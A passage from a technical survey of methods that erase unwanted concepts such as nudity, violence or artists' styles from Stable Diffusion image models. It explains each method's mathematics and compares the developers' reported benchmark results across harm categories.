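The published version repeats this 1,000 times. Suppose the frozen copy predicts 0.20 for a cell without a prompt and 0.30 with "nudity". With η = 1, the target is 0.20 − (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.10. Guidance then enlarges the effect during image generation. If the finished model predicts 0.10 with "nudity" and still predicts 0.20 without a prompt, a guidance scale of 7.5 gives 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.20) = −0.55, compared with 0.95 in the original model.

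A higher η removes more of the concept but does more damage to the model's pictures of other things. In the original paper's tests, η = 1 removed 83% of nudity cases and lowered a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects by 7%. With η = 3 the figures were 88% and 14%, and with η = 10 they were 92% and 34%.

The ESD-x variant of ESD trains only the cross-attention layers, and the ESD-u variant trains the rest of the U-Net. The choice matters because cross-attention depends directly on the words of the prompt. The researchers compared two similar pictures of a car, only one of which came from a prompt with the word "car". The cross-attention layers contributed to the car only in that picture, while the self-attention layers, through which parts of the picture influence one another, contributed in both.

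ESD-x therefore suits concepts that users have to name. It removed Van Gogh's style when the prompt mentioned him and hardly affected other painters, whereas ESD-u also removed some of his style from their pictures. ESD-u worked better for nudity, where its wider effect helps because many I2P prompts produce nude pictures without mentioning nudity.

Erasure can also remove only the most recognizable features of a concept. After ESD-u erased "church", the model left out crosses but still drew the buildings, and a classifier recognized a church in 54.2% of the pictures, down from 73.8%. Erasing violence could similarly remove the blood but leave the attack.

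According to *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), many methods that retrain a model still use ESD's training target as their main erasure term.

### Choosing what appears instead

ESD specifies what the model should move away from, but not what it should draw instead. In concept ablation, the user chooses the replacement, a broader or similar concept called an anchor. For Grumpy Cat, a cat famous from internet memes, the anchor is "cat". Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, adopted this approach after first training the model to do badly on pictures of the unwanted concept, which also spoiled pictures of closely related concepts.

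The method starts with 200 prompts about cats, written by ChatGPT, from which the original model generates 1,000 pictures. Replacing "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in each prompt gives a matching set of target prompts. The main version of the method adds noise to a cat picture and minimizes

‖ε′(zₜ, a) − ε′(zₜ, c)‖

where ε′ is the prediction of the model in training, a is the anchor prompt and c is the target prompt. Training treats the first prediction as fixed, so only the response to "Grumpy Cat" moves. A simpler version pairs the cat pictures with the "Grumpy Cat" prompts and continues ordinary training, but it learns more slowly and harms related concepts more. Both versions also train on cat pictures with their correct prompts. Without this, the word "cat" inside "Grumpy Cat" could shift the meaning of "cat" itself.

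Kumari and colleagues compared erasing concepts by changing the text embedding, the cross-attention keys and values, or the whole U-Net. When they changed only the embedding, a small spelling mistake in the prompt could make the model generate the erased concept, Grumpy Cat, again. Changing the cross-attention weights made the erasure more robust to such mistakes.

The method takes about five minutes per concept. Its developers designed it for specific characters and objects, artistic styles and memorized training images, which all have more obvious anchors than a harm such as hate.

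SalUn, from Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, applies the same idea of replacement to nudity and also selects which weights to change. The original model first generates 800 pictures from "a photo of a nude person" and 800 from "a photo of a person wearing clothes". SalUn then calculates the gradient of the ordinary training loss on the nude pictures, which measures how strongly each weight affects the model's performance on them. Weights whose gradient is at least as large as the median may change, and the rest stay as they are:

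θ′ = θ + m ⊙ Δθ

θ stands for the original weights and Δθ for the changes that training makes. The mask m is 1 for a sensitive weight and 0 for any other, and ⊙ multiplies m and Δθ entry by entry, so only the sensitive weights, about half of the total, can change. Training brings the model's prediction for the nude prompt closer to its prediction for the clothed prompt, while ordinary training on the clothed pictures preserves image quality.

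Fan and colleagues tested different mask sizes by removing airplanes from a small diffusion model. The model still generated airplanes when they protected 90% of the weights, and it stopped when they protected only 10%, but its other images got worse. Which weights the mask selects also matters, since a random mask gave unstable results and sometimes produced pure noise.

### Rewriting attention without training

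Unified Concept Editing (UCE) replaces one concept with another in a single calculation, which takes less than a minute. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, change only the two matrices in each cross-attention layer that turn text embeddings into keys and values. For either matrix, the user supplies a list E of concepts to edit, a replacement for each, and a list P of concepts to preserve. UCE looks for the new matrix W that minimizes

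Σ_E ‖W cᵢ − W_old cᵢ*‖² + Σ_P ‖W cⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖²

where W_old is the original matrix, cᵢ is the embedding of a concept to edit, cᵢ* is its replacement and cⱼ is a concept to preserve. The first sum is small when the text "nudity" produces the keys and values that used to belong to its replacement. The second is small when the preserved concepts produce the same ones as before. Both are sums of squares in W, so setting the derivative to zero gives the best matrix directly:

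W = (Σ_E W_old cᵢ* cᵢᵀ + Σ_P W_old cⱼ cⱼᵀ) · (Σ_E cᵢ cᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼ cⱼᵀ)⁻¹

Suppose embeddings have just two numbers and W_old leaves them unchanged. "Nudity" is (1, 0), and its replacement, which the user also wants to preserve, is (0, 1). The formula gives a matrix with the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), which sends both embeddings to (0, 1), as intended. The matrix also changes phrases that were on neither list. A phrase at (0.8, 0.6), which lies mostly in the direction of "nudity", ends up at (0, 1.4), with nothing left in that direction. In this way, an edit to one word can affect its near-synonyms. But a prompt whose embedding has no component in the direction of "nudity" passes through unchanged, even if it usually leads to a nude picture.

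Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so the second bracket has no inverse when the lists are short. A third term solves this problem, as *Empty SPACE* explains. It penalizes any difference between W and W_old, which also helps preserve other concepts.

The replacement depends on the task. For an artist's style, Gandikota and colleagues use a general word such as "art". For nudity, they use the empty prompt, so the word has about as little influence as no word at all. They also edited 20 terms from I2P at once, including "hate", "suicide", "theft" and "cruelty". Several of these were search terms used to build the benchmark, as with SLD, so tests on I2P favor the method.

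The matrices can hold only a limited number of edits. After UCE removed 100 artists, the FID on everyday captions was 15.09, close to the original model's 14.49. After it removed 500, the FID was 72.40 and the images no longer matched their prompts well.

### Concepts that hide in neighbouring words

Changing what "nudity" maps to may not be enough, because the text encoder adds information from the surrounding words to each word's embedding. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *MACE* by replacing the embedding of "puppy" in a prompt with that of the end-of-prompt marker. The model still drew a puppy.

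MACE (mass concept erasure) therefore begins by applying nearly the same calculation as UCE to the words that appear alongside the target. If the target is "airplane" and the replacement is "sky", each of the other words in a prompt about an airplane gets the keys and values it would have if "sky" replaced "airplane" in that prompt. The word "airplane" itself stays the same at this stage.

The second stage deals with the target word and uses pictures. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates eight images of the concept, and Grounded-SAM, a tool that finds and outlines whatever a text describes, marks the region where it appears. This gives a mask M that is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. Training then reduces

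‖A ⊙ M‖²

where A is the attention map of the target word, which records how strongly each part of the picture responds to it. The loss adds up these squared values over all the layers and all the tokens of the target phrase. As the attention inside the mask falls, the word loses its hold on the region where the concept would have appeared.

In this stage, MACE trains a LoRA module for each concept instead of the full attention matrices. A LoRA module is a pair of thin matrices whose product acts as a small correction to the original matrix. Training lasts 50 updates and concentrates on noise levels 200 to 400 out of 1,000, which come late in generation. At the earlier, noisier levels, portraits of Bill Clinton and Bill Murray are both still vague faces, so a change there could affect portraits of anyone named Bill.

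The last stage merges the modules. A plain weighted average makes them interfere with one another, so MACE solves another least-squares problem to find one matrix that gives each target phrase the output of its own module. Lu and colleagues tested this by erasing 100 celebrities and checking whether a face classifier still recognized 100 others. With the weighted average, it recognized the others in 32% of the pictures. Least-squares merging raised this to 62%, and also concentrating on the late steps raised it to 85%. With both changes, the classifier recognized the erased celebrities in 4% of the pictures.

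For sexual content, MACE erases four target phrases, "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual", and replaces them with "a person wearing clothes". These are few compared with the many ways a prompt can lead to a nude picture.

### Training against evasive prompts

*Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) argues that editing keys and values is a weak defence against paraphrase. A model that has lost the link between the word "car" and pictures of cars may still draw a jeep, because the edit acts on the text rather than the picture's content. Receler instead works on the output of the cross-attention layers, where the text has already influenced the picture. It inserts a small network, called an eraser, after each of these layers and adds the eraser's output to the layer's own. Together, the erasers have only 0.37% as many parameters as the U-Net.

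Receler leaves the model's original weights unchanged and adds new weights, called erasers. This makes it similar to steering, and someone with the separate files could presumably run the model without the erasers. But the erasers are trained in advance, using ESD's target.

Two additions refine the training. The first keeps the erasers from affecting the whole picture. Receler averages the attention maps for the concept's words and applies a threshold to get a mask M of the places where the concept appears. It then penalizes whatever an eraser adds outside the mask:

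‖o ⊙ (1 − M)‖²

where o is the eraser's output. When the concept is "nudity", this should leave the background and furniture alone.

The second addition is adversarial training, which alternates between improving an attack and improving the defence. Receler first freezes the erasers and learns a few extra vectors, which need not correspond to real words, to put after the concept's embedding. It trains these vectors to bring the erased model's prediction back to what the original model would have predicted for the concept. Receler then freezes the vectors and trains the erasers to suppress the concept despite them, and the cycle repeats. The hope is that erasers that withstand these artificial prompts will also withstand ordinary paraphrases.

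*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents AdvUnlearn, which uses the same principle but changes a different part of the model. In each round, it searches for a slightly altered prompt that brings the concept back, then applies ESD's training target to that prompt. Adding this search to ESD without any other change made ordinary pictures worse, raising the FID from 18.18 with plain ESD to 26.48. AdvUnlearn therefore also penalizes any change from the original model's predictions on a set of harmless prompts.

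Most erasure methods modify the U-Net, but AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder because this gave a better balance between resisting attacks and keeping image quality. The trained encoder can also replace the one in other diffusion models, so one round of training can protect several models. However, protection in the text encoder only works if the U-Net receives its encoded text from that encoder.

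Adversarial training can also be combined with closed-form editing. According to *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), a method called RECE alternates between editing the value matrices and calculating a new embedding that would get around the edit.

### What newer methods try to repair

Much of the recent work tries to limit the damage erasure does to everything else. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) traces part of the damage to how methods such as UCE add a correction to the weights. Each row of a weight matrix is a vector, which the paper calls a neuron. Adding a correction changes the lengths of these vectors and the angles between them, as well as their directions. In the two-number example, the rows of the original matrix were (1, 0) and (0, 1), both of length 1 and at right angles. After the edit they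 were (0, 0) and (1, 1), of lengths 0 and about 1.4.

Orthogonal Concept Erasure rotates the neurons instead. It multiplies every neuron w in a layer by the same matrix R, for which RᵀR = I. This guarantees that

‖Rw‖ = ‖w‖ and (Rwᵢ) · (Rwⱼ) = wᵢ · wⱼ

so all the lengths and angles stay the same. Like UCE, it calculates the result directly, without training. When there are several concepts to erase, it no longer matches them to their anchors one vector at a time, because those demands can conflict. It works with subspaces instead, which contain all the directions that a group of concepts spans.

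The rotation keeps (1, 0) and (0, 1) at right angles, so it can't send both to the same place, as UCE did in the example. It is also reversible, so anyone who knew R could undo it exactly. The method therefore preserves the rest of the model better in principle, but it rearranges the information in the weights without deleting any.

*Empty SPACE* addresses the same problem by changing the attention matrices in repeated closed-form steps that end in a sparse matrix, one with many zeros. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* covers requests that arrive one after another. Each new edit changes an already edited model and may disturb the earlier edits.

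### What each method needs

All these methods need a name or phrase for the concept, but they differ in what else someone must supply or generate.

| Method | Weights it changes | Other text it needs | Finished images it trains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Cross-attention (x) or the rest of the U-Net (u) | None | None |
| Concept ablation | Usually cross-attention keys and values | An anchor and prompts about it | About 1,000 of the anchor |
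| SalUn | About half of the weights | A safe replacement | For nudity, 800 unsafe and 800 safe |
| UCE | Cross-attention keys and values | A replacement, which may be empty, and concepts to preserve | None |
| MACE | Cross-attention keys and values | A replacement and concepts to preserve | Eight per concept, with masks |
| Receler | New modules after cross-attention | None | None |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | Harmless prompts | None |

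The original model can generate all the images in the table, so nobody has to collect pornography from the web. But erasure then depends on how the model depicts the concept, a weakness it shares with steering. SalUn's approach works for nudity because "a photo of a nude person" reliably produces one. A prompt about discrimination may produce a picture of an ordinary person, as Chen and colleagues noted, and training on such pictures could train the model to suppress people instead of hateful content. MACE also needs something that Grounded-SAM can outline. A weapon is easy to outline, but humiliation is hard because it depends on how the people in a scene relate to one another.

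Methods that need only text can be applied to any category. Huang and colleagues, for example, trained one version of Receler on "nudity" and another on a set of concepts that included hate, harassment and violence. For "hate", ESD and Receler remove whatever the model associates with that word, which may not be the intended content.

Erasure also requires a safe replacement for the unwanted concept. "A person wearing clothes" is a clear alternative to nudity, but it's less obvious what should replace self-harm or harassment. UCE avoids this choice by using the empty prompt.

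Training a model to erase child sexual abuse can itself be a problem. SalUn and MACE would have to generate images of the abuse to erase it, and even ESD starts to generate an image from the phrase. UCE needs only the words, and "child abuse" is one of the 20 terms that Gandikota and colleagues edited.

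## Developers' own tests, harm category by harm category

Most published figures for these methods come from their developers, who also chose the settings, the rival methods and the counting rule. Three sets of results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 give the inappropriate rate for each I2P category. The SLD results date from 2022 and those for Li and colleagues' vectors from 2023. The third set, a comparison of earlier methods in the 2025 CASteer paper, mostly repeats figures that first appeared with Receler in 2023. All three sets cover a model and methods from that period. Because they include three tests of SLD and two of ESD, they also give some idea of how much a method's score depends on who measures it.

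### SLD at four strengths

Schramowski and colleagues generated ten pictures per I2P prompt with the unmodified model and with each SLD setting, or about 47,000 pictures for each. The table gives the percentage of pictures that Q16 and NudeNet together classified as inappropriate.

| Category | No removal | Negative prompt | Weak | Medium | Strong | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 40 | 18 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 9 |
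| Harassment | 34 | 16 | 24 | 17 | 13 | 9 |
| Violence | 43 | 24 | 36 | 23 | 17 | 14 |
| Self-harm | 40 | 16 | 27 | 16 | 10 | 7 |
| Sexual | 35 | 12 | 23 | 14 | 9 | 6 |
| Shocking | 52 | 28 | 41 | 30 | 20 | 13 |
| Illegal activity | 34 | 14 | 23 | 14 | 9 | 6 |
| Overall | 39 | 18 | 29 | 19 | 13 | 9 |

At the Max setting, the overall rate of flagged pictures fell from 39% to 9%, a reduction of about 77%. Violence (14%) and shocking images (13%) still had the highest rates. Shocking prompts fell by three-quarters, close to the average, but remained high because they started from by far the highest rate. Violence remained high because it fell by only two-thirds, the smallest reduction of any category. It also fell the least at the Weak setting, by 16%, compared with 34% for sexual prompts. This fits the observation that Weak removes blood splatters but not severe injuries.

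Schramowski and colleagues write that negative prompts reduce inappropriate content less than SLD does, but their table supports this only for SLD's Strong and Max settings. When SLD's text describing unsafe content was used as an ordinary negative prompt, the rate of inappropriate images fell to 18%, slightly below the 19% for SLD's Medium setting. The negative prompt matched or beat Medium in every category except violence. The reasons to use Medium are therefore that it changes the pictures less and leaves the negative prompt free for other uses.

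The averages also hide large differences between prompts. For a user who runs 25 prompts, the expected share of inappropriate pictures from the worst prompt fell from 96% to 72% with Strong and 60% with Max. If every prompt had the same 9% chance of producing a flagged picture at Max, the worst of 25 prompts would have about three flagged pictures out of ten, or 30%. The 60% estimate means that the remaining flagged pictures are concentrated on certain prompts, for which even the strongest setting often fails.

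This worst case also varies by category. At Max, it was 36% for sexual prompts, 67% for shocking ones and 68% for violence. It rises with the number of prompts, reaching about 50% for the sexual category and almost 100% for the shocking one at 200 prompts. Schramowski and colleagues attribute much of that gap to false alarms from Q16, because a maximum over many prompts captures the classifier's worst mistakes as well as the model's.

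The country-name test, which uses prompts such as "japanese body", covers only nudity, but it avoids the overlap between SLD's unsafe text and I2P's search terms. At the Strong setting, the average share of explicit pictures across 50 countries fell from 35% to 9.25%, and Japan's share fell from over 75% to 12%. SLD reduced the bias but did not remove it, as countries whose prompts produced more nudity before SLD still tended to produce more afterwards (Spearman correlation of 0.52).

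Schramowski and colleagues also tried toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection made for testing language models. The Strong setting cut the rate of inappropriate images from 40% to 10%. But many of the images showed little more than random letters, so the result is weak evidence that the setting removes harmful scenes.

### The user study of image quality

To check whether SLD made pictures worse, Schramowski and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They generated ten pictures per setting for each of the 200 prompts in DrawBench, a prompt set for testing image generators. Workers saw pairs of pictures, one made with SLD and one without. In some tasks they chose the picture of higher quality, and in others the one that fitted the caption better, or they could say they were indifferent. Three people judged each pair.

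Depending on the setting, workers rated the SLD picture as equal or better in quality in 62% to 64% of answers, and as equal or better in fitting the caption in 59% to 61%. Schramowski and colleagues conclude that users slightly preferred SLD, but these figures include every "indifferent" answer. If 26% of answers had been "indifferent" and the rest had split evenly, the "equal or better" figure would have been 63% (26% + 37%) without any overall preference for SLD.

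The appendix has better evidence. As the setting got stronger, workers moved from indifference towards preferring the SLD pictures, perhaps because steering made the scenes more cheerful, with happy pets and the like. The FID worsened, from 14.43 without SLD to 18.76 with Max, which suggests that the pictures as a group became less like real photographs. Both results can be right, since people may like a cheerful picture that is less typical of real ones. The study at least makes it unlikely that SLD obviously damages ordinary pictures.

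### Adding a safety vector to other methods

Li and colleagues tested whether different methods can work together. They added their combined "anti-sexual" and "anti-violence" vector to the original model, to SLD and to a version of ESD from which its developers had erased nudity. They generated five pictures per prompt and counted a picture if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it. These are the inappropriate rates in percent:

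| Category | No removal | Vector | SLD | SLD + vector | ESD | ESD + vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 41 | 29 | 18 | 20 | 32 | 29 |
| Harassment | 34 | 18 | 15 | 14 | 27 | 26 |
| Violence | 44 | 30 | 21 | 16 | 41 | 30 |
| Self-harm | 44 | 28 | 19 | 14 | 35 | 26 |
| Sexual | 38 | 22 | 15 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Shocking | 51 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 41 | 41 |
| Illegal activity | 34 | 23 | 17 | 14 | 33 | 25 |
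| Overall | 41 | 27 | 20 | 16 | 32 | 27 |

On its own, the vector cut the overall rate of inappropriate content from 41% to 27%. SLD alone cut it to 20%, and adding the vector to SLD lowered it to 16%. Adding the vector to ESD lowered the rate from 32% to 27%.

The vector alone removed about a third of the flagged pictures. If it had also removed a third of those that SLD and ESD missed, adding it to them would have left about 13% and 21% of pictures flagged, respectively. The actual rates were 16% and 27%, because SLD and ESD had already removed some of the pictures the vector can remove, or because the remaining pictures were harder cases.

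Adding the vector did not always help. With SLD, the rate for hate rose from 18% to 20%. This rise could easily be chance, because the published error margins there are nearly three percentage points either way and match one standard error for a category of this size. With ESD, the rate for shocking images stayed at 41%, which is more puzzling because the vector lowered that category's rate by 15 points on the original model and by 7 points with SLD.

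The two vectors also reduced harms they were not named for. Compared with the original model, harassment fell by the largest proportion, 47%, while sexual content fell by 42%. Violence fell by 32%, about the same as illegal activity. This gives some support to Li and colleagues' idea that sex and violence underlie other categories, but the "anti-violence" vector was not especially good at reducing violence.

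Li and colleagues also tested prompts that explicitly ask for safe pictures, such as "an exciting Halloween party, no violence". Image generators often handle "no" badly, so Stable Diffusion may draw what the user ruled out. Adding a vector trained for the kind of safety each prompt requested reduced the rate of sexual pictures from 43% to 26% and the rate of violent ones from 46% to 32%.

The vector made ordinary images only slightly worse. On COCO captions, the FID rose from 14.09 to 15.98 and the CLIP score fell from 31.33 to 31.03. SLD's FID in the same test was 19.35.

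### Seven earlier methods in one table

The third set of results, from the CASteer paper, covers more methods and is probably the easiest to misread. Gaintseva and colleagues compare their method, both with and without clipping, to seven earlier ones. One of these, Forget-Me-Not, erases a concept by training the model to reduce its attention to the concept's words. The table below gives the earlier methods' rates in percent, ordered from lowest to highest overall rate.

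| Category | No removal | Receler | UCE | ESD-u | SLD | ESD-x | Concept ablation | Forget-Me-Not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 44.2 | 28.6 | 36.4 | 26.8 | 22.5 | 34.1 | 40.8 | 37.7 |
| Harassment | 37.5 | 21.7 | 29.5 | 24.0 | 22.1 | 30.2 | 32.9 | 25.0 |
| Violence | 46.3 | 27.1 | 34.1 | 35.1 | 31.8 | 40.5 | 43.3 | 47.8 |
| Self-harm | 47.9 | 24.8 | 30.8 | 33.7 | 30.0 | 36.8 | 47.4 | 46.8 |
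| Sexual | 60.2 | 29.4 | 25.5 | 35.0 | 52.4 | 40.2 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| Shocking | 59.5 | 34.8 | 41.1 | 40.1 | 40.5 | 45.2 | 57.8 | 58.1 |
| Illegal activity | 40.0 | 21.3 | 29.0 | 26.7 | 22.1 | 28.9 | 37.9 | 37.0 |
| Overall | 48.9 | 27.0 | 31.3 | 32.8 | 33.7 | 36.6 | 45.9 | 47.8 |

Most of these figures are two years older than the paper. The values for the original model, Forget-Me-Not, SLD, ESD-u, UCE and Receler exactly match those in Huang and colleagues' 2023 table, which labels ESD-u "ESD". That table doesn't include concept ablation or ESD-x, so those two columns must come from elsewhere.

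The caption in Gaintseva and colleagues' paper mentions only Q16, but the text says they also used NudeNet. In the source, Huang and colleagues counted a picture if either classifier flagged it, which settles the counting rule. Q16 alone would also be unlikely to produce a 60% rate on sexual prompts, since it performs poorly on pornography.

Receler has the lowest overall rate, 27.0%, and an erasure proportion of 45%, but SLD has a lower rate for hate and UCE for sexual prompts. ESD-u does better than ESD-x in every category, as expected from its developers' reasoning about indirect prompts.

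Forget-Me-Not and concept ablation hardly changed the overall rate. I2P's indirect prompts may not be the reason, because both methods also failed on much easier tests in which the prompt named the erased concept. Huang and colleagues erased ten everyday categories, such as airplanes and dogs, one at a time, and then used the prompt "A photo of" followed by the erased category. An object detector found the erased object in 92.9% of the pictures after Forget-Me-Not and in 88.5% after concept ablation, compared with 96.1% for the original model. The two methods' I2P results may reflect poorly chosen settings as much as a limit of the methods.

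In the same experiment, indirect wording weakened two of the other erasure methods, ESD and UCE, much more than Receler. With the simple prompt, the erased object appeared in 17.1% of the pictures for both ESD and UCE and in 14.9% for Receler. Huang and colleagues then had ChatGPT write more complex descriptions, which might not name the object. The rates rose to 39.9% for ESD and 42.4% for UCE, but only to 17.6% for Receler. I2P prompts are more like these descriptions than like "A photo of a dog", which probably helps explain Receler's lead on I2P. The lead is much smaller there, though, where harms such as hate have no single visual form for an eraser to learn.

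### One model, three rates for sexual prompts

All three sets of results use Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the I2P prompts, but they differ in how often the model produces inappropriate pictures, particularly from sexual prompts. The results for SLD differ even more. The rates below are in percent, and the first column uses SLD's Medium setting.

| Test | Schramowski and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
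|---|---|---|---|
| No removal, sexual | 35 | 38 | 60.2 |
| No removal, overall | 39 | 41 | 48.9 |
| SLD, sexual | 14 | 15 | 52.4 |
| SLD, overall | 19 | 20 | 33.7 |
| ESD, sexual | – | 18 | 35.0 |
| ESD, overall | – | 32 | 32.8 |

The gap between 35% and 38% could come from random variation and minor differences in set-up. Li and colleagues' table doesn't specify a strength for SLD, but its SLD rates are within three points of those for the Medium setting in every category. Two research groups therefore got nearly the same results for SLD using similar rules.

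The 60% rate needs another explanation. Huang and colleagues' rates for the original model are three to eight percentage points above Schramowski and colleagues' in the six other categories, but the difference is 25 points for sexual prompts. A broader definition of nudity would raise the rate mainly in this category, unlike a general difference such as another set of random seeds.

The two tests may well use different definitions of nudity. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia. Huang and colleagues' separate count of nudity on I2P also includes breasts, buttocks, bellies, armpits and feet. If their main I2P table used the same list, an image of a topless woman would have counted as nudity there but not in SLD's own test.

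A broader definition could also explain SLD's poor result of 52.4%. In the separate nudity count, SLD halved detections of female breasts and genitalia, from 309 to 154, but detections of armpits and feet only fell from 291 to 287. SLD often covers a naked figure with a bikini, which leaves armpits and feet bare. If these parts also counted in the main I2P table, a picture could still be classed as inappropriate after SLD had added the bikini.

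SLD's strength setting, which Huang and colleagues' table doesn't give, may also have played a part. Across the six other categories, SLD removed 31% to 49% of the flagged pictures. In its developers' own tests, it removed 16% to 33% in those categories at Weak and 42% to 60% at Medium, so Huang and colleagues' setting or set-up may have been somewhat milder than Medium. But a mild setting alone wouldn't explain why flagged pictures from sexual prompts fell by only 13%, because in the developers' tests the sexual category was among those that fell furthest at every strength.

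The counting rule is the most likely cause of the 60% and 52% rates, but this is an inference from the pattern. To confirm it, someone would have to apply both rules to the same pictures.

Nudity counts also depend on who runs them. Gaintseva and colleagues list NudeNet detections on I2P for the earlier methods, using a confidence threshold of 0.6. They report 646 detections for the original model, while Huang and colleagues report 870. Both counts include feet, bellies and armpits. The table shows how much each method changed the number of detections.

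| Method | Huang and colleagues | Gaintseva and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not | +16% | −34% |
| SLD | −30% | −67% |
| UCE | −40% | −72% |
| ESD-u | −56% | −81% |
| Receler | −59% | −82% |

The ranking is the same in both columns, but the reductions differ in size. SLD removes less than a third of the detections in one column and two-thirds in the other. The difference could come from the confidence threshold, the software version, the settings or the random seeds, and the two tables aren't enough to tell which.

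ESD ended with similar overall rates of flagged pictures in the two tests, but the starting rates differed. The rate fell from 41% to 32% in Li and colleagues' test, a 22% reduction, and from 48.9% to 32.8% in Huang and colleagues' test, a 33% reduction. In Li and colleagues' test, ESD cut the rate by 53% for sexual prompts but by only 7% for violence and 3% for illegal activity, as one would expect if only nudity had been erased. The reductions in Huang and colleagues' test were more even, at 42% for sexual prompts, 24% for violence and 33% for illegal activity, probably because they had erased other concepts as well as nudity.

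Rates from different papers therefore can't be compared directly, even when the papers list the same model, benchmark and classifiers. Comparing proportional reductions is no safer, as the nudity counts show. Comparisons within one table are more reliable, though the researchers who ran them were usually promoting their own method.

### Why sexual content is the easiest target

Despite these differences, inappropriate content usually falls by the largest percentage on sexual prompts. In the comparison of seven methods, this holds for ESD-x (33%), ESD-u (42%), UCE (58%) and Receler (51%). It also holds for SLD at its Max setting in its developers' own test (83%), although the falls for self-harm and illegal activity were almost as large. With Li and colleagues' vector, sexual prompts had the second-largest fall. The clear exceptions are the two methods that barely worked and SLD in Huang and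 colleagues' test, where the counting rule is the likely reason.

The category with the smallest reduction varies by method. For UCE and Receler it was hate, which fell by 18% and 35% respectively. For both versions of ESD and for SLD at Max it was violence. With Li and colleagues' vector alone, hate and shocking images tied for the smallest reduction, at 29%. Shocking images usually have the highest rate after removal, partly because they start so high, at 51% to 60%.

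Nudity has several advantages as a target. It looks much the same from one picture to the next, ordinary words describe it, and clothes provide an obvious replacement. It is also easy to score. Under the genitalia-only rule, a method succeeds with NudeNet as soon as it covers one part of the body, even if the pose and the setting remain sexual. (Q16 could still flag the picture.)

Hate lacks these advantages. A hateful picture may depend on a symbol, a caricature or who is doing what to whom, and erasing the word "hate" may do little more than remove angry faces. The measured reductions in hateful images are also less certain because there are so few hate prompts.

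The shocking category covers search terms as different as "obscene gestures" and "bodily fluids". A raised middle finger and a pool of vomit look little alike, so a single direction or replacement is unlikely to handle both. Q16 classifies the whole image, so it may still flag a grim scene after the worst details are gone.

Two results suggest that methods aimed at nudity act mainly on nudity. In Li and colleagues' test, the nudity-erased ESD model cut the rate for sexual prompts by more than half, but for shocking and hate prompts by only about a fifth. Schramowski and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers filtered sexual pictures out of its training data. Its rate for sexual prompts was 29%, down from 35% for version 1.4, but its rate was almost the same for shocking prompts (51%, down from 52%) and higher for hate prompts (44%, up from 40%). The two versions also use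 different text encoders, so filtering may not be the only cause of these differences.

Abstraction can't be the whole explanation. Illegal activity sounds as hard to draw as hate, but SLD's Max setting cut it by 82% and Receler cut it by 47%, nearly as much as sexual content. The search terms for illegal activity included "drug use" and "vandalism", which may usually involve recognizable things such as syringes and graffiti. The overlap between SLD's unsafe text and the I2P search terms doesn't explain the order either. The text contains three of the four search terms for violence and only two of the four for sexual content, yet violence fell the least and sexual content the most.

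## Steering with and without clipping

The comparison of seven earlier methods also has two columns for CASteer, labelled "w/o clip" and "clip". The labels refer to whether CASteer clips the steering strength at zero, not to the model CLIP.

### What clipping prevents

For a steering vector s and an image patch with cross-attention output c, the clipped rule is

α = max(β⟨s, c⟩, 0)

c_new = c − αs

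Without clipping, α is β⟨s, c⟩. When a patch's projection ⟨s, c⟩ is negative, α is also negative, so steering adds a multiple of s instead of subtracting one. The table shows where two patches end up if their projections start at +0.8 and −0.5.

| β | From +0.8, either version | From −0.5, without clipping | From −0.5, with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.8 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
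| 3 | −1.6 | +1.0 | −0.5 |

At β = 2, the setting in the main experiments, the patch that starts at +0.8 ends at −0.8 with or without clipping. The patch that starts at −0.5 shows no sign of the concept. Clipping leaves it there, but without clipping it ends at +0.5, so steering adds the concept it is supposed to remove.

Gaintseva and colleagues saw signs of this effect when they removed nudity from SDXL and from SANA, a newer diffusion model that uses a transformer instead of a U-Net. They ran the I2P prompts at several values of β and counted the exposed body parts that NudeNet detected. Without steering, NudeNet detected 282 in SDXL's images and 91 in SANA's.

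| β | SDXL, without clipping | SDXL, with clipping | SANA, without clipping | SANA, with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 | 89 | 20 | 17 |
| 1.5 | 51 | 49 | 11 | 6 |
| 2 | 27 | 26 | 9 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 20 | 13 | 9 | 2 |
| 3 | 16 | 13 | 16 | 2 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 | 21 | 2 |

At β = 1, where no patch can cross from negative to positive, clipping makes little difference. On SANA, the count without clipping falls to 9 and then climbs back to 21 as β increases, while the count with clipping stays at 2. Gaintseva and colleagues suggest that patches with negative projections start to show nudity when β is high. The results fit this explanation, but the counts are small, and the rise on SDXL from 16 to 20 could be chance. High β also degrades Stable Diffusion 1.4's images even with clipping, raising its FID on COCO captions from 13.02 at β = 2 to 36.54 at β = 4.

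*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly that unclipped steering can add a concept. It used steering with β = 2 to turn horses into motorcycles in SDXL. This worked, but prompts for motorcycles then produced horses. For the motorcycle prompts, the pictures' CLIP similarity to "horse" rose from 51.8 to 68.3, and their similarity to "motorcycle" fell from 70.7 to 52.9. Steering with β = 2 is a reflection, so it always swaps concepts in both directions. The effect should be weaker for nudity, because its opposite is less clearly defined than the motorcycle that replaced the horse.

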